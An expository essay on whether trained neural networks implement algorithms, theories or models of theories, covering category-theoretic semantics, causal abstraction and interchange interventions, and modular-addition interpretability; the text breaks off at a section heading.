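# Algorithms, Theories or Models of Theories: What Trained Neural Networks Implement, and the Categorical Deep Learning Approach

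## Algorithms, theories and models of theories

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, the weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on examples. Trained networks recognise objects in photographs, play Go, write text and add numbers. Researchers disagree about what a network has learned when it does one of these tasks well. It may have learned a definite procedure, general laws of its subject, or just a collection of local rules that happen to cover the examples. Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside trained networks and try to decide between such answers case by case. Category theory, a branch of mathematics about objects and the maps between them, provides exact definitions for some of the terms in the dispute.

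The units of a network are arranged in layers, and each unit has a number called its activation. In the cognitive scientist Smolensky's description of such systems, the influence of unit i on unit j is the activation of i times the weight of the connection from i to j. Unit j combines these influences and applies a simple formula to the total, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The input sets the activations of the first layer, and the activations of the last layer are the output.

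Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and an optimiser repeatedly adjusts all the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss. This loss depends only on the outputs, so two settings of the weights that give the same outputs on the training examples get the same score, whatever happens in the layers between. Many set-ups also penalise large weights, which favours some settings over others but still doesn't prescribe a procedure. The philosopher Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, gives the example of a network that learns to map 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 4, 6, 8 and 10. The network may double the input and add two, or add one and then double, or it may have memorised the four pairs. Testing it on 5 could reveal memorisation, but no input can distinguish the first two procedures, because 2x + 2 and 2(x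 + 1) are always equal.

### One clock, three notions

The group axioms are a theory in the logician's sense. They use three symbols, which stand for an operation that combines two elements, a neutral element, and an inverse for each element. They require that the operation is associative, that combining an element with the neutral element leaves it unchanged, and that combining an element with its inverse gives the neutral element. The axioms do not specify what the elements are.

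On a 12-hour clock, with twelve o'clock written as 0, "combine" can mean "add", so combining 9 and 5 gives 2. The neutral element is 0, and the inverse of 5 is 7. Every group axiom holds, so the clock is a model of the theory. The integers under addition are also a model, and so are the six ways of moving an equilateral triangle onto itself, where the order of the moves matters.

"Add, then subtract 12 if the sum is 12 or more" is an algorithm. Given 9 and 5, it computes the intermediate value 14 and returns 2. A different algorithm gets 2 without computing 14. It converts each hour to an angle at 30 degrees an hour, adds 270 and 150 to get 420, and reads off the position 60 degrees past the top. A table of all 144 pairs gives the same answers with no intermediate value. "Just add" is a heuristic that is right for the 78 pairs whose sum is below 12 and wrong for the other 66.

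The clock satisfies the group axioms but does not contain them. Judged by its outputs, a network that answers all 144 pairs correctly is therefore a model of the axioms, but so is a lookup table, which makes this a weak claim on its own. The claim that the network runs an algorithm is about its intermediate values. If the network holds the theory, it must also be able to apply it to other groups, for example by using the fact that, in every group, combining x with a and x with b gives the same result only if a and b are the same.

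Physicists use "theory" more loosely. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, for example, let them calculate orbits, tides and the fall of a stone from masses, positions and velocities. A logician calls any set of sentences a theory, while a physicist expects a theory to describe some subject economically. The two senses are still closely related, because a particular solar system is a model of Newton's laws in roughly the sense that the clock is a model of the group axioms.

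A "world model", in machine learning, is something else again. It is a set of states of the domain together with a map from inputs to those states. For the clock, the input "start at nine, wait five hours, wait three more" maps to the state 5. A network can keep track of the state in this way and hold no general law about it. (Machine-learning writers also call the trained system itself "a model", which does not help.)

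### Categories, functors and natural transformations

*Position* (Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues, 2024) proposes category theory as a common language for network architectures. It defines a category as a collection of objects with arrows between them. Every object A has an identity arrow id_A, and whenever an arrow f ends where an arrow g begins, there is a composite arrow g∘f. Composing an arrow with an identity leaves it unchanged, and in a chain of three arrows it makes no difference which adjacent pair is composed first. Sets form a category, with functions as the arrows. A group also forms a category, with a single object and each group element as an arrow from that object to itself. For example, a 24-hour clock becomes one object with 24 arrows, "advance by h hours" for h from 0 to 23.

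A functor F from one category to another maps objects to objects and arrows to arrows, with F(id_A) = id_F(A) and F(g∘f) = F(g)∘F(f). One functor from the 24-hour category to sets maps the single object to the set of 24 positions on a 24-hour dial, and each arrow to the matching rotation. Another functor, G, maps the object to the set of 12 positions on an ordinary dial, and each arrow to the matching rotation of that dial. G maps the arrow "advance by 12" to the identity function, which leaves every position unchanged.

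A natural transformation α from F to G picks, for each object X, an arrow α_X from F(X) to G(X), such that for every arrow f from X to Y

α_Y ∘ F(f) = G(f) ∘ α_X.

With the two dials, α converts 24-hour time to 12-hour time, so 21:00 becomes 9. Advancing 21:00 by five hours on the 24-hour dial gives 2, which α leaves as 2. Converting 21:00 to 9 first and then advancing by five hours on the 12-hour dial also gives 2. The equation requires the two orders to agree in this way for all 24 arrows.

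### Lawvere's functorial semantics

The mathematician William Lawvere applied these notions to theories in his Columbia thesis, *Functorial Semantics of Algebraic Theories* (1963). His construction also uses products. The product of objects A and B is an object A × B with an arrow to each of them, called a projection. For any object X, each pair of arrows from X, one to A and one to B, comes from exactly one arrow from X to A × B followed by the projections. For sets, A × B is the set of ordered pairs (a, b) with a in A and b in B.

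Lawvere (1965), in *Algebraic Theories, Algebraic Categories, and Algebraic Functors*, defines an algebraic theory as a category whose objects are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, where n is the product of n copies of 1. An arrow from n to 1 is an operation with n inputs. Every theory includes the projections, such as "return the third of five inputs", and a particular theory adds other operations. The usual statement of a theory, in symbols and equations, determines such a category, and every such category can be stated this way, usually in several ways. For example, the theory of groups can be stated with multiplication, inverses and a neutral element, or with division and a neutral element, and both statements determine the same category.

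For groups, three arrows generate the rest: m from 2 to 1 (combine), e from 0 to 1 (the neutral element) and i from 1 to 1 (invert). The axioms become equations between composite arrows:

- m(m(x, y), z) = m(x, m(y, z)), two routes from 3 to 1 that count as one arrow;
- m(x, e) = x = m(e, x), as arrows from 1 to 1;
- m(x, i(x)) = e = m(i(x), x), again from 1 to 1.

Composition produces all the other arrows. The arrows from n to 1 are the expressions that can be built from n letters by combining and inverting. Two expressions count as the same arrow when the axioms prove them equal. Combining x with y and combining y with x are different arrows from 2 to 1, because the axioms don't prove them equal.

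A model of the theory is a product-preserving functor from this category to the category of sets. One such functor sends 1 to the set of twelve hours. Because it preserves products, it must send 2 to the set of 144 pairs of hours and 0 to a set with one element. It sends the arrow m to clock addition, which is a function from pairs of hours to hours. It sends e to the function that picks out 0, and i to the function that takes each hour to its inverse, such as 5 to 7. The axioms then hold automatically, because a functor respects composition and so sends two composites that are the same arrow in the theory to the same function.

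A homomorphism, the usual structure-preserving map between groups, is a natural transformation α between two such functors. The condition for the projections forces α to act on each coordinate of a pair separately, and the condition for m then becomes α(x + y) = α(x) + α(y). Reading a 24-hour clock as a 12-hour clock satisfies this equation, so it is also a map between two models of the group axioms.

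The construction also shows exactly how a model can fail to determine its theory. "x then y" and "y then x" are different arrows in the theory of groups, but the clock sends both to the same function. It also sends "combine x with itself until there are twelve copies" and "the neutral element" to the same function. The clock therefore satisfies equations that are not in the theory of groups. A learner who has seen only this clock has evidence that fits three theories equally well: the theory of groups, the theory of groups where order never matters, and the theory of groups where twelve copies of anything cancel out. Lawvere proved that a theory can be distinguished from the others using all its models together, the homomorphisms between them, and the functor that sends each model to its set of elements. The n-input operations of the theory are then exactly the natural transformations from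 n-tuples of elements to elements, that is, the operations available in every model that every homomorphism respects.

Some theories cannot be expressed using only equations between operations. The standard example is the theory of fields, whose axioms make an exception for division by zero. More expressive logics need categories with more structure. *Presenting Neural Networks via Coherent Functors* (Pugh, Grundy and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic with "and", "or" and "there exists" to present networks themselves as models of theories. Gavranović and colleagues instead use monads, a related way of describing operations, whose algebras serve as models.

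### Hypotheses about what training produces

Many interpretability researchers, and a fair number of people at the large AI laboratories, suspect that training finds programs. They compare training to Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable scheme from the 1960s that considers every program that could have generated the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. The program-synthesis hypothesis is that gradient descent produces the same kind of object by a very different method. "Program" here means a computation made of small pieces that each take in only a few values, which rules out a giant lookup table.

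Some of the evidence is direct. In InceptionV1, a network that labels photographs, researchers found a unit that responds to cars and takes its input from units that detect wheels, windows and car bodies in the expected places. Small networks that learn arithmetic sometimes memorise their examples and then, much later, start answering unseen questions correctly, which is called grokking. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that measures of the network's internal complexity typically fall when this happens, as one would expect if something more compact had replaced the memorised examples.

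The rest of the case is indirect. To approximate an arbitrary smooth function of d variables within an error ε, any continuous scheme needs a number of parameters that grows at least as fast as ε^(−d/r), where r measures the smoothness. For an image with a million pixels, that number is impractically large. Networks still learn to classify such images, so the functions they learn must have special structure. Functions that a modest circuit of logic gates can compute are known to need only a modest network. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues trained a vision network on correct labels and another of the same design on random labels. Both fitted their training labels almost perfectly, but only the one trained on correct labels did well on new images. The two networks had the same capacity, so capacity cannot explain the difference. A preference for short programs could, since correct labels have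 a short explanation and random labels have none.

This is suggestive but not specific to programs, because almost any preference for simple functions would account for the random-label result, whether or not those functions have the parts of a program. The defenders grant that clean decodings are rare, but reply that the tools may be unsuitable, since Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to an old microprocessor running Atari games and could not recover its logic, although the chip runs programs by design. They also grant a harder difficulty, which is that programs are discrete while weights vary continuously. If the weights change gradually from those of one program to those of another, there is no obvious point at which the first program stops and the second begins.

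One can accept that trained networks implement programs and still doubt that anyone will be able to read them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats readability as a further conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that the generalising algorithms networks learn are human-understandable.

If a network runs a specific algorithm, it should be right on unseen inputs of the same kind, and its errors should be traceable to a particular step, such as one that runs out of numerical precision. Whether the algorithm also helps with new tasks depends on what training can adjust. A procedure for 12-hour clocks is useful for a 13-hour clock only if training can change the 12 separately. Morrison defines implementing an algorithm in terms of how fast the network learns other tasks. A network that computes 2x + 2 needs one adjustment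 to reach 4x + 2 and two to reach 4x + 4, while a network that computes 2(x + 1) needs two to reach 4x + 2 and one to reach 4x + 4. He trained two small networks, identical except for their random starting weights, on the same doubling task and then retrained them on such variants. One learned 4x + 4 and similar functions faster, and the other learned 4x + 2 and similar functions faster. This is only an illustration with two networks, but it distinguishes algorithms that no test of outputs can tell apart. Researchers can also look directly for an algorithm's intermediate values.

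The heuristics hypothesis predicts patchier behaviour. Researchers have argued for it from studies of arithmetic in language models and of networks trained on planetary orbits. A network that relies on many rules, each covering part of the inputs, should do well where training examples were dense and fail where they were sparse, and no single faulty step should explain the failures. The rules should help little on a new task, because rules such as "just add" were correct only for the old one. If there are enough rules to cover every test input, however, accuracy can't be used to distinguish them from an algorithm.

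Hardly anyone claims that networks hold theories in the logician's sense. Some people do hope that large networks trained on scientific data will hold theories in the scientist's sense, so that a network trained to predict enough orbits might learn the law of gravitation. This hypothesis makes the boldest prediction about new tasks. A network that held Newton's laws and had seen only orbits should need few examples to learn to report the forces, or to handle a solar system with different masses.

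A network that is only a model of a theory should give correct answers throughout its own domain but have no advantage outside it. A network that does clock addition perfectly would be no better prepared to learn the symmetries of a triangle, though clock addition and those symmetries both obey the group axioms. Pugh and colleagues regard trained networks as models of a theory, but that theory describes the network's architecture. Whether the network has captured a theory of its subject is a separate question. A network can also be a model and run an algorithm at the same time, as the clock-adding network can.

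Some writers doubt that algorithms are the right description at all. Morrison counts the philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland, Lillicrap and Kording, and Cao and Yamins among them, though their own claims are more guarded than that.

In *Neural Representation and Neural Computation*, Churchland and Sejnowski (1990) contrast the brain's style of computation with symbolic expressions and logical inference. They reject the idea that thinking consists of operations on sentences in the head. Fodor and Pylyshyn, who defend that idea in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, read the Churchlands as holding that everyday notions such as goals and beliefs mislead psychologists into the computational approach. Yet Churchland and Sejnowski speak of computation throughout, and they expect explanations at the level of networks and systems. Their argument does not rule out turning hours into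 angles and adding the angles, which involves no sentences. Paul Churchland went further and identified a theory with a way of dividing up the space of possible activation patterns, a division fixed by the connection strengths. On this view, the answer to a new input depends on which region its activation pattern falls in.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue from compression. Under a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough never to lose. Go needs so many rules that nobody knows the number, and the rules left out of any short list still matter a great deal. They report that networks that classify photographs do not readily compress below about 100,000 parameters, and that a person could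 not read even the compressed versions. Their explanation is that most of the information comes from the world, and much of the world is plain detail, such as the fact that balloons are rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. They would change their minds if there were a language in which an engineer could write down a strong Go network directly, with no training, and they allow that such a language may turn up.

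Their case is against short descriptions. A program of 100,000 parts is still a program.

In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) see no good reason to expect a short formula for a brain, a network or anything else produced by repeated optimisation. For example, a compact equation called the Gabor filter describes cells in V1, an early visual area of the brain, fairly well. An early layer of a deep network trained to categorise objects predicts them better, but has no such equation. They argue that we can still understand why the system had to come out roughly as it did. The task explains the solution if it is so demanding that all good solutions resemble one another. If there are many unrelated solutions, the one we find is largely an accident of history. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) summarises their companion argument, which is that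 an explanatory model should still map onto the mechanism of its target, with room for abstraction.

On both accounts, forecasting a network's behaviour on new inputs requires looking at its training data, objective and architecture, because no summary much shorter than the network will reproduce its answers. The same applies to new tasks. Lillicrap and Kording say that the learning rule and the loss function are far more useful than the finished weights to someone who wants to change what a system does. But they also expect good compact models wherever the world itself is simple, such as for the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves. Clock arithmetic is surely simpler than that, so a complete decoding of a network that adds hours would fit their view as well as it fits the program-synthesis hypothesis. The two views differ only on tasks like playing Go and recognising photographs.

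## An algorithm matched to an untrained language model

Morrison uses learning speed as the criterion for whether a network implements an algorithm, after rejecting two others. The first is input-output behaviour, which can't distinguish 2x + 2 from 2(x + 1). The second, which most philosophers and interpretability researchers accept, is that the network has parts that match the algorithm's steps. On this criterion, a network implements 2(x + 1) only if some intermediate part corresponds to x + 1, and 2x + 2 only if some part corresponds to 2x. Morrison finds this criterion unproductive because nobody has found such parts in the vast majority of networks, and they may not exist.

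His two networks each had one input node, layers of eight, four and eight nodes, and one output node. From their learning speeds, he concludes only that the network that learned 4x + 4, 8x + 8 and 12x + 12 faster does not implement 2x + 2 but might implement 2(x + 1), and that the other network does not implement 2(x + 1) but might implement 2x + 2.

With only two networks, the gap may be no larger than the ordinary variation between training runs. It may also arise only because one network's last layer is easier to rescale. The mappings 4x + 4, 8x + 8 and 12x + 12 are multiples of 2x + 2, so if the output node just adds up its inputs, a network can get from 2x + 2 to any of them by scaling the weights and the constant that feed that node, whatever the earlier layers compute. Morrison also mentions applying the definition to image classifiers, which would be a much better test.

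He also accepts an odd consequence, which is that the algorithm a network implements depends on its learning rule and its training data. The same weights could then count as one algorithm under one optimiser and as a different algorithm under another. (The inductive bias probe, which researchers have used on transformers trained on planetary orbits, also judges a network by what it learns next.)

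### Swapping activations between inputs

Most interpretability researchers still match parts, but they use interventions to make the matching stricter. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) starts from causal models, which are sets of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. Algorithms and networks both fit this description. An intervention overrides a variable's rule, for example by fixing its value, and lets everything downstream run as usual.

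An algorithm A is a causal abstraction of a network N if some translation between them makes interventions on the two have matching effects. Write τ for the translation of states, ω for the translation of interventions, and Run for the values that all the variables end up with. Then for every permitted intervention i on the network,

τ(Run(N under i)) = Run(A under ω(i)).

Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening on the algorithm. The equation for natural transformations also equates two routes, and some authors have defined causal abstraction in categorical terms.

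Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small circuit that takes four bits. The variable B1 is 1 if the first two bits are equal and 0 otherwise. B2 does the same for the last two bits. The output C is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal. A cut-down version of their network computes the same function by subtraction. Its first layer has four units:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x2 − x1);
- h3 = max(0, x3 − x4) and h4 = max(0, x4 − x3).

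The sum h1 + h2 is 0 if the first two bits are equal and 1 if they differ, and h3 + h4 indicates the same for the last two. Later units compute the absolute difference between the two sums, which is the output y. So y = 0 translates to C = 1, and y = 1 translates to C = 0. The hypothesis to be tested is that h1 and h2 together correspond to B1, and h3 and h4 to B2.

An interchange intervention runs the system on one input, the base, but sets a variable to the value it has on another input, the source. Let the base be 1, 1, 0, 1, so B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and C = 0. Let the source be 1, 0, 0, 0, so B1 = 0, B2 = 1 and C = 0. If B1 is set to its source value during the base run, B1 and B2 are both 0 and the algorithm outputs C = 1. In the network, the first-layer activations are 0, 0, 0, 1 on the base and 1, 0, 0, 0 on the source. Copying h1 and h2 from the source into the base run gives 1, 0, 0, 1.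 Both sums are now 1, so y = 0, which translates to C = 1 as predicted. This match is informative because neither input gives C = 1 on its own.

Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

However, this test doesn't settle Morrison's example. Both of his algorithms have one input and one intermediate value. Copying the value of 2x from a run on the input 3 into a run on the input 1 gives 6 + 2 = 8, and copying the value of x + 1 gives 2 × 4 = 8. Both results match the answer for the input 3. A unit whose activation identifies x can be read as either 2x or x + 1, depending on how one labels its values.

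In most networks, a variable may be spread over many units that also carry other information. Researchers therefore use an alignment map φ, a reversible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They apply φ to the base and source activations, copy some of the new coordinates from source to base, apply the inverse φ⁻¹, and run the rest of the network. In distributed alignment search, the usual method, gradient descent adjusts φ until the outputs after swaps agree with the algorithm's, and researchers then measure accuracy on held-out swaps. The original version allowed only orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the activations, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction.

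### Several algorithms in one network

A perfect score would be stronger evidence for an algorithm if no other algorithm could get one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether several can, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The researchers tried only two candidate algorithms on it, both made of logic gates. Both fitted the network with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 1, and each fitted it in several different places.

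They also worked in the opposite direction and looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that compute XOR on their own. They found many, and a single circuit had several consistent interpretations as a sequence of logic gates.

The explanations conflict about which intermediate values the network computes, or where. They are not just correct descriptions of one program at different levels of detail, because Méloux and colleagues kept the behaviour and the level of detail fixed. They suggest that one could stop requiring a unique explanation and ask only that an explanation predicts the network's behaviour or helps to control it. That may be enough for many practical purposes, but it means giving up the claim that the network runs one particular algorithm.

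### Any algorithm, any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a much stronger result. If φ can be any reversible function on each layer, then under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves that task. The result covers interchange interventions, including swaps of several variables at once and swaps that use values from earlier swaps.

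The theorem depends mainly on two assumptions. Every layer must be injective in the input, which means that different inputs always produce different activations there. Every layer must also be surjective onto the output, which means that for each possible answer, some setting of that layer's activations makes the network give it. The theorem also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one after another, as sentences can, that the network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order with a unit to spare in each layer, and that the network solves the task.

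These conditions are common. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the usual architecture for language models, are almost surely injective when their weights are random, ignoring rounding. Surjectivity can fail in language models with large vocabularies, because some tokens may be unable to receive the highest score, but this seems rare in practice.

The proof goes through the layers in order. Because of injectivity, a layer's activations identify the input and any earlier swaps. There are only countably many possible inputs and swaps but uncountably many real numbers, so φ can give each of these activation patterns a different number in every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole pattern, and therefore the value of any variable.

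A new swap usually produces a mixture of coordinates that belongs to no existing pattern. The algorithm prescribes an answer for this mixture. By surjectivity, some activations make the network produce that answer, and there are uncountably many of them, so φ⁻¹ can send the mixture to one that is not yet in use. Doing this for every mixture, layer by layer, makes the network's answer match the algorithm's after every swap.

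In this construction, the map itself carries out the algorithm. It is in effect a lookup table with an entry for every possible swap, which Sutter and colleagues describe as extreme overfitting. The theorem does not show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, or that a learned map would work on new inputs, so the researchers ran experiments to test both.

### Alignment maps for random weights

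The experiments compared three kinds of alignment map: the identity, which leaves the units unchanged; orthogonal matrices; and reversible neural networks of adjustable size, which can be strongly non-linear. The main task, hierarchical equality, replaces each bit in the four-bit problem above with a vector of four numbers. The network had three layers of 16 units each and answered almost perfectly after training.

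With linear maps, the algorithm that computes both equalities fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse. This agreed with earlier work and seemed to show where the network represents the two equalities. With non-linear maps, the fit was close to perfect in every layer. Even in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about equality, the most complex maps gave a fit of over 80%.

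One algorithm, which copies the first vector and then computes the answer in a single step, stayed near 50% accuracy with all three kinds of map, about what guessing would give on a yes-or-no question. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, since the first vector does seem to be recoverable from the activations. They may well be right, but the maps people can train don't yet fit every algorithm to every network.

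The result for language models, on a task called indirect object identification, is more striking. In this task, a sentence introduces two people, say Juana and then Kristi, and continues "Kristi gave it to", which should be completed with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. If this variable takes its value from a sentence in which the giver was named first, the algorithm outputs "Kristi" instead.

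Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in the middle layer of Pythia language models, which were released at many stages of training. The models they tested had 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the 160-million and 410-million models ever learn the task, but with non-linear maps the algorithm fitted randomly initialised models of every size with 100% accuracy. The fit was worse for the fully trained 31-million and 70-million models, perhaps because their activations become less varied late in training, which leaves the map less information to use.

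An untrained model doesn't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover this experiment, but the explanation is probably much the same. Random layers preserve information about which sentence came in, the later layers will produce either name if they receive suitable activations, and the map is itself a trained neural network that can learn to connect that information to those activations.

Training did affect how complex the map had to be. The 410-million-parameter model starts to get the task right at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly from the start, as did a four-layer map except for a dip around step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached that fit later. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the linear maps are the ones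 that reflect what the model computes, but say that they can't justify it formally. They also point out that linear maps sometimes score higher than the model itself, so these maps may be learning some of the task as well.

A further experiment trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, and the accuracy was low. If the map had found a variable for who is giving, it should have worked for any names, so it had probably learned something about the particular names instead.

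### Which maps to allow

The obvious repair is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. The theorem then no longer applies, and untrained networks no longer appear to implement the algorithm. But a linear map will miss a variable that a network really uses but stores non-linearly, and there is growing evidence that networks sometimes do this. Csordás and colleagues, for instance, found recurrent networks that store sequences in a non-linear form. The dilemma in the title of the 2025 paper is that an algorithm can be found in any network unless the map is strictly limited, but strict limits may hide an algorithm that is really there.

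Researchers had the same argument some years ago about probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a variable off a network's activations. Some proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, and others proposed reporting its accuracy together with its complexity. They never agreed on a standard. Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the kind of map case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear storage.

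*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its consistency measure doesn't rule out gerrymandered maps and lists three partial safeguards: giving each variable of the algorithm its own separate group of low-level variables, penalising maps that implicitly assume away causal influence, and intervening on several variables at once, which reveals interactions that single swaps miss. The first would block the construction in the theorem if the groups consisted of actual units, because the construction needs φ to mix the units first. The third would not block it, because the theorem already allows for interventions on several variables.

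Geiger and colleagues approach the problem through an older debate in philosophy. If any mapping from physical states to computational states counts as implementation, then a rock runs every program. David Chalmers answered such arguments, known as triviality arguments, by requiring that the parts of the system have the same causal relations as the parts of the computation. Geiger and colleagues replace this requirement with an exact version, causal abstraction, but they agree that it doesn't settle which mappings to admit.

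One of their examples shows how much depends on this. In a second circuit for the four-bit problem, the variable D1 is 1 if the first two bits are equal, and D2 computes the final answer directly from all four bits. The output copies D2, so D1 has no influence on it. If we keep D1 but replace D2 with a new variable that is 1 exactly when D1 and D2 are equal, the relabelling is reversible and turns this circuit into the first one, where B1 affects the output. Setting B1 in the relabelled circuit amounts to changing D1 and D2 together in the original.

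They propose studying such questions together with generalisation and prediction, and treating what a variable represents as part of the same problem. This gives a reason besides complexity to reject a map. The map that failed on new names, for instance, is a poor explanation because it doesn't predict what happens in the next sentence. But some non-linear maps generalised to held-out swaps in random networks, so the standard depends heavily on which new cases one tries.

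### Spurious pathways in linear maps

A variable that has no effect on a model's output can also look important through a linear map. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment in which a language model chooses between "is" and "are" using one direction in its activations, where negative values give a singular verb and positive values a plural one. An added unit records the gender of the subject, −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman", but has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't change the model's behavior.

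Suppose both subjects, being singular, have the value −1 along the number direction. An alignment map can use a coordinate that lies halfway between the gender unit and the number direction. Swapping this coordinate from "the woman" into "the man" adds 1 along both the gender unit and the number direction, so the number value moves from −1 to 0, the boundary between "is" and "are". A linear map that also stretches the space can double this change, and then the model writes "are". The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, although the model never uses the gender unit.

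They call the result a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with a causally unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can always join two such directions if the inputs are well enough separated, and that a rotation can too under stricter conditions.

They then found parasite features in real models. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, they trained a map to make masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, a rule that no competent model of English would follow. Rotations alone had some effect, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates had a strong effect.

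The other case is more worrying because the hypothesis was plausible. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and the hypothesis, from a benchmark for interpretability methods, was that it might use a variable for carrying the one. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, which has a carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly richer map succeeded.

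Further tests cast doubt on this apparent discovery. When the researchers moved activations in the map's two coordinates, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. Removing both coordinates lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random coordinates left it at about 99.1%. The researchers could also make the same carry signal shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which a real carry variable would not be expected to do. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, they could align the direction that separated singular from plural subjects with the one that changed the verb.

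So these checks can expose a spurious match even when interchange-intervention accuracy is high. They are not conclusive, because language models can compensate for removed parts, and Llama may still represent the carry in some non-linear way.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks share an interpretation, without proposing an algorithm. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. If alignment maps were unrestricted, all algorithms for a task would be equivalent and this definition would be useless, so Sun and Toneva tie an interpretation to a chosen level of abstraction.

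Their procedure makes variants of each network by altering parts that play no role in the task. It then checks whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, measuring closeness by how well a linear transformation maps one set of activations onto the other. If the two networks work in the same way, the other network should be closer about half the time. The score, called congruity, is 1 in that case and 0 if a network is always closer to its own variant.

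To calibrate the score, they wrote six transformers by hand that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of them sort the list first and two use counting. They made 100 variants of each. Variants of the same method had high scores with one another. Different sorting methods averaged 0.43 with one another and only 0.01 with the counting methods, so the score also reflected broad similarities between methods.

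Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit for indirect object identification and Pythia models share another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected. If this result holds up, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply what they learn to one with 2.8 billion.

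The method doesn't require guessing an algorithm or training a map onto it, and training that map is how the untrained models got their perfect scores. It still relies on a linear measure of similarity, and for the language models it relied on earlier work to identify which parts don't matter. Méloux and colleagues found that such circuits are not unique either. A high score also doesn't show whether two networks share an algorithm or a collection of heuristics.

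## Small networks that add modulo a prime

Addition modulo p is clock arithmetic with p hours instead of twelve. The inputs a and b are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, and the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. The addition table has only p² entries, so researchers can test a network on every possible input. Partly for this reason, networks that learn this task are the best-studied examples of trained networks that seem to run a specific algorithm.

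Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, set p to 113 and trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs (a, b). The network first looks up an embedding, a learned vector of 128 numbers, for each of a and b. An attention layer mixes these vectors in proportions that depend on the inputs. The mixture then passes through 512 units, each of which computes a weighted sum and replaces it with zero if it is negative. Finally, the network gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, and the answer with the highest score is its prediction.

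The network soon got every training pair right but stayed poor on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement is called grokking, and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. Memorisation could not explain the accuracy on unseen pairs, so Nanda and colleagues looked for the procedure the network had learned.

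### The clock algorithm

They concluded that the network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. Later researchers called this the clock algorithm. It uses several frequencies k, and for each one, w stands for 2πk/p. The steps for one frequency are:

1. Represent a by the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, and b by (cos wb, sin wb).
2. Multiply coordinates to get the point for the sum: cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb, and sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
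3. Give each candidate c the score cos w(a+b−c), which equals cos w(a+b) cos wc + sin w(a+b) sin wc.

The network then adds up the scores from all its frequencies. Step 3 is easy for a network because cos wc and sin wc don't depend on the input, so they can be weights. Step 2 is harder, because both factors in each product depend on the input.

If p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, the right answer is 2. At frequency 1, each unit adds 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees to the angle. The point for 3 is (−0.90, 0.43) and the point for 6 is (0.62, −0.78). Step 2 gives (−0.22, 0.97), which is the point for 2. Candidate 2 scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 come close, with scores of 0.62. The numbers are in a different order around the circle at each frequency, so different wrong candidates come close. Adding the scores from all three frequencies gives 3 for candidate 2 and −0.5 for every other candidate.

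The wrong candidates tie here because 1, 2 and 3 are the only distinct frequencies for p = 7. For p = 113 there are 56, and a network that uses only a few of them scores some wrong candidates higher than others.

### Finding the frequencies and removing them

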